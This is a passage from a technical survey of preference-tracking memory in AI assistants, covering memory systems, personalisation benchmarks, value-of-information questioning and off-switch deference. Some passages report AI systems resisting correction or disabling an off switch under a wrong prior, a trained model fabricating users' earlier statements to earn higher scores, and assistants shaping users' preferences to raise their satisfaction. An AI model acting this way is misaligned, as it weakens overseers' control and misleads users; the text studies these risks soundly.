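Skipping uninformative turns mattered most. HyperTrace skipped 49% of the turns, and when it processed every turn instead, its predictions got worse and its cost rose by nearly half. But the version without skipping wrote slightly better profiles of the users, and its replies were a little closer to the answers people had chosen.

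On PersonaMem-v2, a later benchmark with simulated users, HyperTrace predicted 38% of choices, compared with 30% for the best competing system. It also kept its lead on PRISM when the researchers withheld 80% of the feedback. These results are encouraging for a system that needs no retraining, but the people in the PRISM sample averaged only 24 turns each. The scores after turn 20 are therefore based on only a few choices per person, most of them made soon after the person started a second session. The scores show that the memory carries over from one conversation to the next, but they don't show whether it can follow someone's tastes for a year.

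Keeping a preference out of memory is hard, as one HyperTrace failure shows. A simulated user's record marked an interest in African literary classics as something not to remember. HyperTrace learned this restriction correctly, but from the same message it also formed hypotheses that the user liked postcolonial literature. Those hypotheses remained after the merge and ended up in the user's profile.

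### Gating each observation

HyperTrace decides at the end of a session how much to remember. An assistant can also decide with every message, using a gate that determines whether and how strongly a new observation can change the stored belief. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a system, called CORE. It is meant to prevent "persona drift", the paper's term for errors that enter the assistant's record whether or not the person has changed.

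CORE divides its information about a user into slots, such as diet, budget and preferred length of answers. Each slot holds a probability for every possible value, including "unknown". When a message arrives, the system estimates what that message alone suggests about each slot. It then calculates how relevant and ambiguous the message is, and how much it conflicts with the stored probabilities.

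Using these measures, a trained router chooses one of three actions for each slot:

- Commit: the evidence is clear and concerns a lasting preference, so it may change the belief. Ana says she has gone off salads for good.
- Defer: the evidence might concern a lasting preference but is unresolved, so the belief stays as it is for now. Ana says she may be getting tired of salads.
- Ignore: the evidence is irrelevant or explicitly temporary. Ana asks for a burger tonight because she is exhausted.

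If the router commits, the belief changes as follows:

New belief in a value ∝ old belief × exp(g × evidence for that value)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the system rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number g, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the update. CORE recalculates g each time from the message's relevance, ambiguity and conflict, and from its own previous confidence. When the router defers or ignores a message, g is 0.

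Suppose g stays at 0.3 and each burger carries the same evidence as under plain updating with β = 1. Each burger then divides the odds that Ana puts health first by exp(0.3) = 1.35 instead of 2.718. After three burgers, the odds have fallen from 4 to 1.63, a probability of 0.619, and the assistant still orders salad.

| Rule | Health first after three burgers | Burgers needed to fall below one half |
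|---|---|---|
| Plain updating | 0.166 | 2 |
| HyperTrace's blend, all burgers in one session | 0.443 | 3 |
| CORE's update with g = 0.3 | 0.619 | 5 |
| CORE, if it defers or ignores every burger | 0.800 | No number is enough |

The same caution slows the assistant down when Ana's tastes really have changed. With a fixed g, it can't distinguish a real change from a bad week. A fixed g only slows learning, much as a lower β would, so a bad week with five burgers would still change what the assistant remembers about her tastes.

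Zhang and colleagues express the log-odds between the right value and a wrong one as the starting log-odds plus the sum of g × evidence over all messages. If misleading messages keep arriving and the system accepts each one in full, the log-odds of the right value fall steadily, however confident the system was at the start. A smaller g slows the fall, but only g = 0 stops it. The system therefore depends mostly on the router to detect misleading evidence from the conversation. If Ana orders burgers without explaining why, the router has little information to use.

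CORE also doesn't store deferred evidence. It can reconsider an earlier hint while that part of the conversation is still available, but if Ana drops one hint a month, CORE may never combine them into enough evidence of a change. *TRANSMEM* handles this better. It collects possible signs of change in a buffer and checks for a change only once it has enough of them.

### Holding firm under pressure

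PERSIST, a benchmark built to test CORE, uses conversations of about 13 turns in three phases. The simulated user first establishes some preferences, then makes ambiguous or passing remarks. The last phase puts pressure on one of those preferences. The six kinds of pressure are authority, conformity, emotional appeals, urgency, returning a favour, and personal relationships. An assistant should hold on to the preference unless the user clearly changes it, and ask when it can't tell.

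The main test used 1,200 conversations. The table compares CORE with the strongest rival, a trained personal agent called RLPA.

| Measure, in percent | CORE | RLPA |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that kept to the established preference under pressure | 80.8 | 71.9 |
| Replies that avoided giving in to unsupported pressure | 76.4 | 66.1 |
| Average probability placed on wrong values (lower is better) | 10.1 | 12.6 |

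CORE's advantage held for all six kinds of pressure. When the pressure came before the user had established any preference, CORE accepted unsupported evidence 21% of the time, compared with 12% afterwards, because it had no reliable belief for the evidence to conflict with. RLPA accepted 32% when the pressure came that early. An assistant that meets Ana for the first time at a noisy table of friends should therefore be slower to draw conclusions than one that has known her for a year.

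A system could score well on PERSIST by never revising its estimate of the user's preferences, so the researchers also tested reversals. When a user stated a clear and lasting change, CORE immediately gave the new preference a probability of 0.58, which rose to 0.74 and 0.82 over the next two turns. When the user was tentative at first and then confirmed the change, the new preference's probability started at 0.43 and rose to 0.66 after the confirmation, making it the most probable. A request that applied only to the current task left the old preference in place.

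That is the right pattern, but these users announced their changes. Ana may just start ordering something else, and the researchers acknowledge that their cautious policy may be slow to notice weakly expressed changes. On a separate benchmark, ALOE, they measured how often each system held the right value when reliable evidence supported changing or confirming it. CORE did so 71.7% of the time and RLPA 68.8%, so CORE's advantage was smaller here than in resisting pressure.

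Tests that removed parts of CORE support the idea that the gate is useful. Without the three actions, the share of unsupported observations that the system committed to memory rose from 11% to 23%. Without the option to ask for clarification, it failed to ask in 43% of the cases that called for it, up from 18%, but removing the option makes such an increase almost inevitable. A more informative comparison used a version that learned to predict the actions but did not use them to revise beliefs. When evidence conflicted with an established preference, this version avoided an unsupported commitment 72% of the time, compared with 83% for the full system, so learning to label the evidence correctly was not enough to match the full system.

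Eight evaluators also read pairs of conversations without knowing which system had produced each one. They preferred CORE in 62 of 96 pairs and RLPA in 22, with 12 ties. CORE's lead was largest when the conversation contained conflicting evidence (24 to 4) and smallest when it didn't (18 to 10). This fits the claim that the gate helps especially with conflicts, although each group had only 32 pairs.

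### Records with evidence, scope and status

CORE's slots are convenient for arithmetic but awkward for preferences that don't fit a predefined list. HabitusMem records each preference as a claim in words and adds three fields that a plain note leaves out: the evidence for the claim, its scope and its status. A record of Ana's week might contain the claim "orders burgers", the evidence "three dinners, 3 to 5 March", the scope "alone, after late shifts" and the status "active". The status would become "superseded" if she changed her mind, or "retracted" if she asked the assistant to stop using the information.

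A second model then acts on the records. In one test, a user asked an agent to buy dog food without naming a brand, a size or an address. The records supplied all three and showed that a second flavour was already in the user's cart. The usual flavour was out of stock, so the agent bought the other one.

For every request, HabitusMem uses a small language model, the writer, to reread the raw history and write a fresh set of records suited to that request. Because it doesn't store a belief and revise it, later updates can't build on an early misreading. This process takes about 17 seconds of computing on one graphics processor for each new request, and the writer can read only as much of the history as fits within its input limit.

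Lu and colleagues tested the system on the 5,000 questions in PersonaMem-v2, some of which involve changed preferences or requests to forget. The table gives the results with Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, answering the questions. A smaller Qwen model graded the open-ended answers, and the table shows these grades on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the answering model received | Multiple-choice questions correct | Score for open answers |
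|---|---|---|
| No history | 44.6% | 25.6 |
| Full history | 56.9% | 22.7 |
| HabitusMem's records | 53.7% | 32.6 |
| The same without evidence, scope and status | 52.4% | 29.3 |
| Records written without seeing the question | 40.0% | 13.5 |
| Records from a writer with no training on updates or selection | 55.3% | 34.5 |

With the best rival memory, the model answered 48.9% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. HabitusMem beat that score, and it did better on open answers than the full history while using about a sixtieth of the text. But the three extra fields account for only 1.3 points of accuracy with this model and 1.9 with another, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Seeing the question in advance added about 14 points with either model, so most of the benefit came from choosing what to include rather than from describing it more carefully.

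The last row fits poorly with the theory behind the system. The designers trained the writer to revise records as new evidence arrived and to select records for a given request, but a writer given the same amount of training only in writing records from the history did slightly better. Training in revising and selecting records did help on VitaBench 2.0, a set of 771 shopping, delivery and travel tasks, but the three fields brought no clear gain there. With Qwen, the agent completed 17% of the tasks on all four attempts using plain notes, compared with 13% using the full records.

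PersonaMem-v2 may also be a poor test of changing preferences. The writer received only the first 7,000 or so of each history's 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). When the researchers filled most of that space with the latest messages instead, accuracy with Qwen fell by 3 points. If the newest messages are less useful than the oldest, the benchmark probably tests whether an assistant recalls what a user said more than whether it detects that the user's preferences have changed.

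A set of 90 made-up cases tested the fields more directly. In each group of cases, the question stayed the same while one detail of the history changed, such as whether the user had withdrawn a preference. The writer correctly marked the withdrawal in all ten cases that had one, but when Qwen and DeepSeek read those records, Qwen respected the withdrawal in only one case and DeepSeek in two. In the ten cases where a preference applied only when the user was with a partner and the user was alone, Qwen answered all ten questions correctly and DeepSeek answered two.

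So a correct record doesn't ensure correct behaviour. The PairPref tests also showed this, as models applied preferences in situations where they could recognise that doing so was inappropriate. For firm instructions such as "stop using this", it would be safer for ordinary code to remove the information before the answering model receives it. The record of the retraction would stay in storage so the writer could avoid learning the same preference again.

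The test cases also have flaws. In one, a user who has "really gotten into jasmine tea" buys some as a gift for a sister, then asks what to choose for themselves. The answer key marks jasmine tea as wrong because the latest purchase was a gift, though most people would consider it a good suggestion.

### Learning from surprise

Instead of writing notes, an assistant can retrain part of the model. Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, give each user an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a shared language model. In every period, the system retrains the adapter on only the 30% of new interactions that look most like signs of drift. It ranks them by this score:

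Drift score = log(probability under the shared model ÷ probability under the user's adapted model) + log(probability under the shared model)

The first term is high when the adapter assigns an interaction a lower probability than the shared model does, which suggests that the adapter hasn't learned it yet. The second term lowers the score of garbled text, which also has a low probability under the shared model.

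Suppose the shared model gives Ana an even chance of ordering a burger or a salad, and her adapter, trained on months of salads, gives a burger 10%. A burger then scores log(0.5 ÷ 0.1) + log(0.5) = 0.92 and a salad −1.28, so the system retrains on the burgers first. CORE treats the same surprise as a reason for caution. Surprise alone doesn't show which response is right, because the first burger is equally unexpected whether it begins a lasting change or just a bad week. Kim and Kim acknowledge that passing noise and abrupt changes of topic can produce false signs of drift. Their system also picks the top-scoring 30% whether or not anything has changed.

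SPRInG's tests have the advantage of using dated texts by real people. They use abstracts by 100 researchers and product reviews by 100 customers, each divided into five periods. The system had to write each person's next text as that person would, and it was scored from 0 to 1 on how many words its text shared with the real one.

| Interactions used for retraining | Abstracts | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
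| All | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| A random 30% | 0.312 | 0.312 |
| The 30% with the highest drift scores | 0.324 | 0.313 |
| The 30% with the lowest drift scores | 0.284 | 0.309 |

The drift score picked out useful examples for abstracts but did no better than chance for reviews, even though the reviews also changed over time. The complete system, which also looks up relevant past texts as it writes, reached 0.350 and 0.326. For abstracts, the lookup helped more than selecting examples by drift score.

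It is also unclear how much of this concerns preferences, because a researcher who moves to a new subject uses new words, and a customer who buys a tent writes about tents. The paper does not treat every difference between periods as a change in preference. Ana could also find and correct a sentence in her notes more easily than a preference spread across thousands of weights.

### How far the tests reach

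PersonaMem-v3, described in the previous section, comes closest to testing memory on everyday behaviour. It tests whether an assistant can follow a changed preference and drop a short-term interest once it has expired. GPT-5.5 scored 80 out of 100 at tracking changes when it used a compact set of running notes, and 73 when it read the full history. When it had to rank posts before and after a short-term interest ended, it scored 46 with the notes and 56 with the full history. A summary seems to help an assistant identify what has replaced an old preference, but to make it harder to tell when a short-term interest should end.

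To protect privacy, the source dataset pools the activity of about ten people with similar interests and draws each user's history from the pool. An interest may therefore appear to fade only because several people's activity has been mixed. Each history also covers only 30 days, which is too short to show which interests will still be there in a year. *PersonaMem-v3* separates lasting from short-term preferences partly by the amount of support, requiring at least 20 points for a lasting preference and 3 for a short-term one. Someone who spends a month planning a wedding could easily pass the higher threshold, even if the interest ends after the wedding.

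The simulated users in the other tests make the problem easier in a different way. A script determines when they change their minds, and the text usually contains a sentence that reveals the change. The script provides a correct answer to score against, which is hard to get from real people. But its writers have to decide which changes are real and which are passing, and a system can do well by learning how they decided. PERSIST and CORE come from the same researchers, so both reflect the same view of what should count as a good reason to update. CORE never trained on PERSIST, so it can't have memorised the answers, but the shared view could still help it score well.

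Language models also did much of the grading. Shen and colleagues repeated their evaluation with a judge from another company and got the same ranking, and CORE's automatic judge agreed well with human graders. These checks make it less likely that the rankings depend on one judge's biases, but they don't show whether a user would have agreed. On VitaBench, one small Qwen model both simulated the customer and graded the result, so an error about what the customer wanted could affect both the simulation and the grade.

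A better test would give real people an assistant for at least six months and randomly assign each person one way of updating its memory. Replaying the same old records through every system would be cheaper, but it can't show what people would have done if the assistant had ordered something else. The researchers would need to record the date of every choice and, if the person agreed, who they were with and the circumstances. They would also have to ask people at regular intervals what had changed, because asking only after unusual orders would miss changes that nobody noticed. Since people partly construct their answers when asked, it would help to repeat the question weeks later and to offer them some choices without the assistant.

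Tests should measure separately how often the assistant rewrites a preference that hasn't changed and how many poor orders it places before it adjusts to one that has. A single accuracy figure would favour assistants that rarely update, because on most days nothing changes. Tests should also score changes that people announce separately from changes they don't mention, which current tests hardly cover.

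Such a study would have to be much larger than previous ones. Suppose one system detects 70% of real changes within two weeks and another detects 80%. To have an 80% chance of finding that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 290 real changes for each system. If people change one relevant preference every six months, researchers would have to follow about 290 people per system for half a year. HyperTrace's test on PRISM used a couple of dozen choices from each of 50 people.

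## Choosing whether to act, ask or defer

At dinner time, an assistant has to use its belief about Ana to decide whether to place an order, ask her a question first, or leave the choice to her.

### What an answer is worth

Let p be the probability that Ana puts health first. The expected utility of a dish is its average utility over the two hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. This is 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p for the salad and p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p for the burger so, as before, the assistant orders the salad when p is above one half. If a truthful answer first settled which hypothesis was right, the assistant would always order the better dish, which has a utility of 2.

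The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing:

Value of a question = expected utility of the best order after the answer − expected utility of the best order now

For p above one half, the answer is worth 2 − (1 + p) = 1 − p. For p below one half, the assistant would order the burger without asking, so the answer is worth p. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this calculation into a rule for assistants. The assistant subtracts the cost of asking from the value of each question it could ask, picks the question with the highest result, and stops asking when no result is above zero.

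After Ana's three burgers, the assistant that allowed for a week-long mood had a belief of 0.654. For that assistant, the answer to a question is worth 0.346 in expected utility, so asking is worthwhile if the act of asking lowers utility by less than that. Plain updating took the belief down to 0.166, so the assistant that used it would order the burger, and an answer is worth only 0.166. If asking lowers utility by 0.25, the first assistant asks and the second doesn't. By the first assistant's belief, ordering the burger without asking has an expected utility of 1.346, compared with 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 for asking. An assistant that overreacts to recent choices is therefore also less likely to ask the question that would correct it.

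These figures cover a single dinner. If the answer also settles the next nine, it could be worth up to ten times as much, though the assistant would learn something from those dinners even without asking.

A common alternative is to ask whenever confidence falls below a fixed threshold, which ignores how much is at stake. Dong and colleagues compared the two approaches on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and vague shopping requests, counting a correct diagnosis ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal. Across tasks and penalties for asking, their rule matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Unlike the threshold, which had to be retuned for each task and penalty, the rule needed no tuning. However, someone must set the penalty for asking a question in the same units as the value of the outcome.

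### Choosing the question

Many systems choose questions by expected information gain, which measures how much an answer should reduce the system's uncertainty:

Expected information gain = entropy of the belief now − average entropy of the belief after the answer

With two hypotheses, entropy ranges from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (even odds). In *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023), GPT-4 proposed eight yes-or-no questions to find out which of ten products a simulated customer wanted, and a program asked the one expected to reduce entropy the most. The program found the right product more often after three questions than GPT-4 alone did after four.

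Information gain worked well there because the only goal was to identify the product. At dinner, the most informative question may hardly affect the order. Suppose the assistant is evenly unsure whether Ana wants still or sparkling water, and the right choice is worth 0.1 to her. It also thinks there is a 2% chance that she is allergic to the nuts in the salad dressing, and a reaction would be a loss of 50 to her. The table treats each question separately, based on truthful answers and a probability of 0.654 that she puts health first.

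| Question | Information gain | Value for tonight's order |
|---|---|---|
| Still or sparkling? | 1.00 bit | 0.05 |
| Health or taste first? | 0.93 bits | 0.35 |
| Allergic to nuts? | 0.14 bits | 0.30 |

The allergy question is valuable because a 2% risk of losing 50 lowers the salad's expected utility from 1.654 to 0.654. Without asking, the assistant would order the burger, worth 1.346. If it asks, it can order the salad 98% of the time, for an average of 1.648. An assistant that chose questions by information gain would ask about the water first, and one that asked only when it was less than 95% sure would never ask about the nuts.

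*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a questioning system that differ mainly in whether they use information gain or the value of information. A language model proposes possible meanings of a request, weights them, and simulates how the user would answer each question. On ambiguous factual questions, the two versions were about equally accurate. But with GPT-5.4-mini, the information-gain version and a third version, which asked until its uncertainty fell far enough, needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as the value-of-information version.

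The researchers also tested REVOIR, the value-of-information system, on simulated household tasks such as making an omelette for someone who wants non-dairy milk. After seeing examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR only matched a system that asked at every opportunity, though it asked about one eleventh as many questions. So the examples account for much of REVOIR's lead in satisfying preferences, while choosing when to ask mostly saved the user's time.

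Even at higher reasoning settings, which gave it more time to think, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions. It seems to have used the extra time to compose its answer.

### Questioning a new user

An assistant has no history with a new user, and there may be dozens of preferences it could ask about. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that preferences tend to be correlated. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. The paper's system, CAPE, learns these correlations in advance from other people's complete preference profiles. It then asks a new user a few questions, updates its probability estimates by Bayes' rule after each answer, and predicts the preferences it didn't ask about.

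The tests used medical, mathematical, social and commonsense problems, 100 of each, with 50 simulated users per problem. Users given the same problem differed in how they wanted the answer explained. Each problem had 15 possible preferences, of which a user typically cared about two to four, and CAPE could ask five questions. On each dataset, it chose questions either by information gain or by asking about the preference with the most uncertain prediction, whichever method had done better in validation. GPT-4.1 then wrote an answer to suit the predicted profile. In the table, 0 is the score of a generic answer and 100 is the score of an answer based on the user's true profile.

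| Method | Medicine | Maths | Social | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to ask | 22 | 29 | 31 | 18 | 25 |
| The same model, trained by reinforcement learning | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 | 68.5 |
| Average user's preferences, no questions | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 | 80.8 |

Bose and colleagues emphasise CAPE's lead over reinforcement learning, 80.8 to 68.5, which it achieved with about 12,000 parameters against the language model's 8 billion. The third row is a stronger baseline: assuming that everyone is average, without asking anything, scored 75.5, so CAPE's five questions added about five points. Knowing the correlations mattered more than choosing the questions well. CAPE needed six random questions to match its score with five chosen ones.

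CAPE adapted its questions to users' answers. When two users answered the same question differently, its next question differed 39% to 62% of the time, depending on the subject. The model trained by reinforcement learning changed its next question at most 28% of the time, and in maths it asked everyone the same questions. Its only training signal was the score of the final answer, which doesn't show which questions helped.

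The simulated users answered briefly and consistently, but real users may not. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that CAPE also cannot help people form preferences they have never considered. A question may prompt someone like the flat-hunter to start thinking rather than recall an answer they already have.

### Training a language model to ask

CAPE does its calculations outside the language model, whereas *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* trains a language model to imitate a Bayesian teacher. The teacher updates its beliefs after every answer and asks the question with the highest expected information gain, regardless of how the answer would affect the final decision. Llama 3.1 8B learned from the teacher's conversations on three kinds of problem: recommending an unseen film after ten questions about pairs of films, working out hidden logic circuits from their outputs, and guessing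 a secret word from feedback on its letters.

One group of students learned to copy only the teacher's questions and decisions. Another also learned to write down the teacher's belief at each turn.

| | Recommended the user's best film | Solved the circuits | Attempts per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3% | 0% | 32.0 |
| Trained on questions and decisions | 9% | 92% | 19.2 |
| Trained on written beliefs as well | 35% | 93% | 3.4 |
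| Bayesian teacher | 41% | 100% | 2.3 |

Written beliefs made little difference for the circuits, where the answers to the questions are parts of the solution. They helped a lot with films, because the student has to turn ten comparisons into a set of weights and then score 40 films. The film students that copied only questions and decisions asked fairly good questions but couldn't use the answers. Replacing their questions with the teacher's hardly improved their recommendations, but an exact program that made the recommendations from the students' own conversations achieved much of the teacher's success.

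The choice of questions mattered too. Students with written beliefs whose teacher had asked random questions found the best film 18% of the time and solved 59% of the circuits. However, a student trained on two of the problems did no better on the third than the untrained model. Qiu and colleagues' models had applied what they learned from flights to hotels, but those models only had to interpret choices, and hotels resemble flights more than films resemble circuits. A designer who wants a model to ask Ana good questions about dinner should probably train it on that task.

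### Letting the person decide

The assistant can propose an order and let Ana accept or reject it, instead of asking her what she values. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this kind of deference in a robot with an off switch. The robot is considering an action that would be worth U to a human, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the human.

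Suppose the human never makes mistakes, and so allows the action exactly when U is positive. If the robot waits for the human's decision, it gets U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. This is never worse than acting immediately or switching itself off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The robot gains by leaving the switch alone, even if it is fairly confident that the action is good, because the human's decision shows whether U is positive.

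The argument for deferring weakens as the human makes more mistakes. If Ana picks the better dish with probability r, leaving the choice to her is worth 1 + r. If the assistant believes with probability 0.654 that its own choice is the better dish, ordering it is worth 1.654, so deferring gains r − 0.654. The values of r in the table are calculated with the Boltzmann model.

| Ana's reliability | Gain from deferring at 0.654 | At 0.80 | At 0.166 |
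|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 0.346 | 0.200 | 0.166 |
| β = 3 | 0.299 | 0.153 | 0.119 |
| β = 1 | 0.077 | −0.069 | −0.103 |
| β = 0.25 | −0.092 | −0.238 | −0.272 |

With β = 1, the assistant should let Ana choose at 0.654 but overrule her at 0.80 and 0.166. The calculation counts only the dinner she ends up with, so any value she places on choosing for herself would have to be added separately.

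Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Gain from waiting = σ² × average sensitivity − |μ| × probability of being overruled

Sensitivity is how quickly the human's chance of approving the action rises as U rises. The second term is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random, say because lightning struck it. Waiting is therefore attractive when the robot is very uncertain and the human's decisions track what is good for them. Their example of the opposite case is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows where it should go and the toddler doesn't understand the road.

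A designer can't secure deference just by making the robot very unsure. Extra uncertainty gives the robot more reason to wait, but also makes it worse at choosing an action to propose, and this loss grows with the number of actions available. On average, the human benefits most when the robot is exactly as uncertain as its evidence warrants.

Too little uncertainty is the more worrying error. For example, the assistant that had never considered menu specials was almost certain, wrongly, that Ana put taste first. By this calculation, it would gain almost nothing from letting her choose, and would overrule her if it thought she ever made mistakes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports a similar objection by Carey, who argues that a robot with a wrong prior about the human's values or rationality may still resist correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that their result assumes the human's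 decision is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

### The same argument as a signalling game

In the original game, the robot's belief about U is simply given. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli and colleagues, in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that this version models an irrational human as someone who tries to minimise their own utility, and that the robot never learns from the person's preferences. Their own version is a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message to the other:

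1. Chance determines the human's utility function and the random errors in their choices.
2. The human sends the robot a set of comparisons, such as "I prefer this dish to that one".
3. The robot updates its belief and either carries out a new plan, keeps the status quo, or defers.
4. If the robot defers, the human chooses between the new plan and the status quo, possibly making a mistake.

The main result assumes that the human has a single utility function, reports honestly, and loses no utility by sending the message. It also assumes that the robot's only goal is to maximise the human's utility, and that both players know the prior over utility functions and the size of the human's errors. Under these assumptions, deferring is always optimal if the human makes no errors and the robot is uncertain, and never optimal if the human makes errors and the robot is certain. If the human makes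 errors and the robot is uncertain, the robot has to compare the expected utilities, as in Ana's table.

Benavoli and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulations, each with 30 error-prone comparisons. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred, while robots that kept a measure of uncertainty sometimes did. How precisely they calculated the uncertainty made little difference. An assistant that stores "Ana likes burgers" without a probability resembles the first robot.

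The assumptions are demanding. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the first version of this work, acknowledges that the two sides are unlikely to share a known prior in practice and that a real exchange may take several rounds. The assumption of a single utility function also matters, because an assistant that mistakes Ana's unsettled preferences for errors may overrule her when it should let her choose.

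If a robot is penalised for contacting a human, it never defers when it is certain of the human's preferences, even if the human makes no mistakes. When it is uncertain, it defers only if the expected benefit exceeds the penalty. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to keep control shouldn't penalise the robot for contacting them. But with no penalty, an assistant would ask the user about every routine choice, such as what to have for dinner.

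### What it costs to ask

How disruptive a question is depends partly on when it arrives. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites experiments from 2004 showing that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do their task, and later work that measured how long they take to recover from a badly timed one. A question about dinner disturbs Ana little when she has just opened the menu, but much more in the middle of a meeting. A fixed penalty per question, as in Dong and colleagues' rule, doesn't account for timing. REVOIR's penalty depends on length instead, with none for short messages and an increasing one for longer messages.

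A proposal can also be hard to judge. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model a user who is more likely to reject a proposal the further it departs from the current plan, because large changes take more effort to check:

P(accept) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−κ × (gain in value − ρ × burden of checking)))

Here κ measures how decisively the user responds, and ρ how much the burden puts them off. Suppose the assistant proposes changes to Ana's dinners for the week. Each change is worth 1 to her, and the burden is the square of the number of changes. With κ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, she accepts a proposal with one change 62% of the time, two changes 50%, three 18% and four 2%, even though every change is an improvement. An assistant that ignored the burden would conclude from her refusals that she disliked the new dishes.

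Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the proposal that reveals most about ρ is one the user will probably reject. For Ana, that is the proposal with three changes. An assistant that always makes the proposal she is most likely to accept will therefore learn slowly how much she can comfortably check.

Their planner takes this into account by working out how each possible response would change its next proposal. In a simulated task where large changes were hard to check, it reached the user's goal 51.5% of the time, compared with 21.5% for the best planner that looked only one step ahead. It had no advantage when changes were easier to check. The simulated users followed exactly the model that the planner assumed, and nobody has shown that real people's refusals fit that model. The model also leaves out the possibility that someone who gets several proposals designed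 to fail may stop reading them.

The wording of a question can reduce the value of the answer. People construct some preferences when asked, so someone who would have named the burger in reply to an open question may say yes to "Shall I get your usual salad?" Suppose Ana says yes 80% of the time if she puts health first and 60% of the time if she puts taste first. If the assistant's probability that she puts health first is 0.654, her answer is worth less than 0.01, compared with 0.346 for a truthful reply to a neutral question. An assistant that takes her yes at face value will also become far too confident that she puts health first.

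Training can make this worse. When Bose and colleagues replaced their terse simulated users with a cooperative one that elaborated on its answers, the model trained by reinforcement learning began to invent earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user accepted them. This let the model score well without learning what the user wanted. A person might correct an invented statement about a peanut allergy, but could easily let a false "as you said, you like spicy food" pass.

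### Orders that can be undone

These calculations change if Ana can correct the order after seeing it. Suppose answering a question lowers her utility by 0.1 and changing a wrong order lowers it by 0.2. At a belief of 0.654, asking first gives an expected utility of 2 − 0.1 = 1.90. If the assistant orders the salad and she changes it whenever it is wrong, the expected utility is 2 − 0.346 × 0.2 = 1.93. Ordering first is better even though a correction lowers her utility twice as much as a question, because she needs to correct the order only about a third of the time.

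In a second test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct an answer instead of treating it as final. With a small Llama model, REVOIR then asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, counting corrections. The other methods asked more questions than before, although a mistake now mattered less because users could correct it.

Acting first has an advantage only if people correct the mistakes. If Ana changes only half of the wrong orders and eats the rest to save trouble, ordering first is worth 1.79, and asking would have been better. With these numbers, ordering first is better only if she corrects at least about nine in ten wrong orders. Simulated users reliably object to wrong answers, so tests with them probably make acting first look better than it would be with real people.

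If nobody can undo the action, ordering without asking is worth only 1.654, and the gap grows with the stakes. An assistant that signs a lease on a belief of 0.654 risks leaving the user in the wrong flat for a year, so even a long and badly timed conversation would be worthwhile. Many actions can be reversed only for a while. Ana can change her dinner until the kitchen starts cooking, so the assistant could show her the order a few minutes before sending it, and ask outright about anything she couldn't send back, such as the nuts.

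## When the system changes the preferences it is learning

Ana can send back a wrong dinner, but a long run of dinners may change what she likes. If the assistant keeps ordering salad, she may acquire a taste for it. Her later choices will then support the assistant's belief that she prefers salad, even if she had no preference to begin with.

Suppose Ana starts out liking the two dishes equally, and each dinner the assistant orders makes that dish worth 0.1 more to her because she gets used to it. An assistant that is 80% confident in health first orders ten salads. The salad is then worth 1 more to her than the burger, so with β = 1 she picks it on 73% of the evenings when she chooses for herself. An assistant that starts at 20% orders ten burgers instead, and she then picks the burger on 73% of those evenings. Each assistant would treat her choices as evidence that its initial guess was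 right.

Both assistants would be right about what Ana likes now, so checking their predictions against her choices wouldn't reveal a problem. A rule for detecting drift could at most show that her tastes had changed, not why. To measure influence, a researcher has to compare her tastes with what they would have been without an assistant.

This loop can occur even when the assistant plans no further ahead than tonight's dinner. The problem gets worse when a system plans ahead and can raise its score by changing the person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If the assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health might work better than encouraging good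 habits. Alice would end up truly satisfied, but in a way that might have horrified her at the start.

### A model in which preferences can change

The usual model for planning is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead to each state, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them and call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

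- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the person's possible "cognitive states", which include anything that affects how they judge an outcome, such as preferences, beliefs and moods
- A, the actions available to the system
- T, the probability of each next state and next cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action
- R_θ, the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to each step

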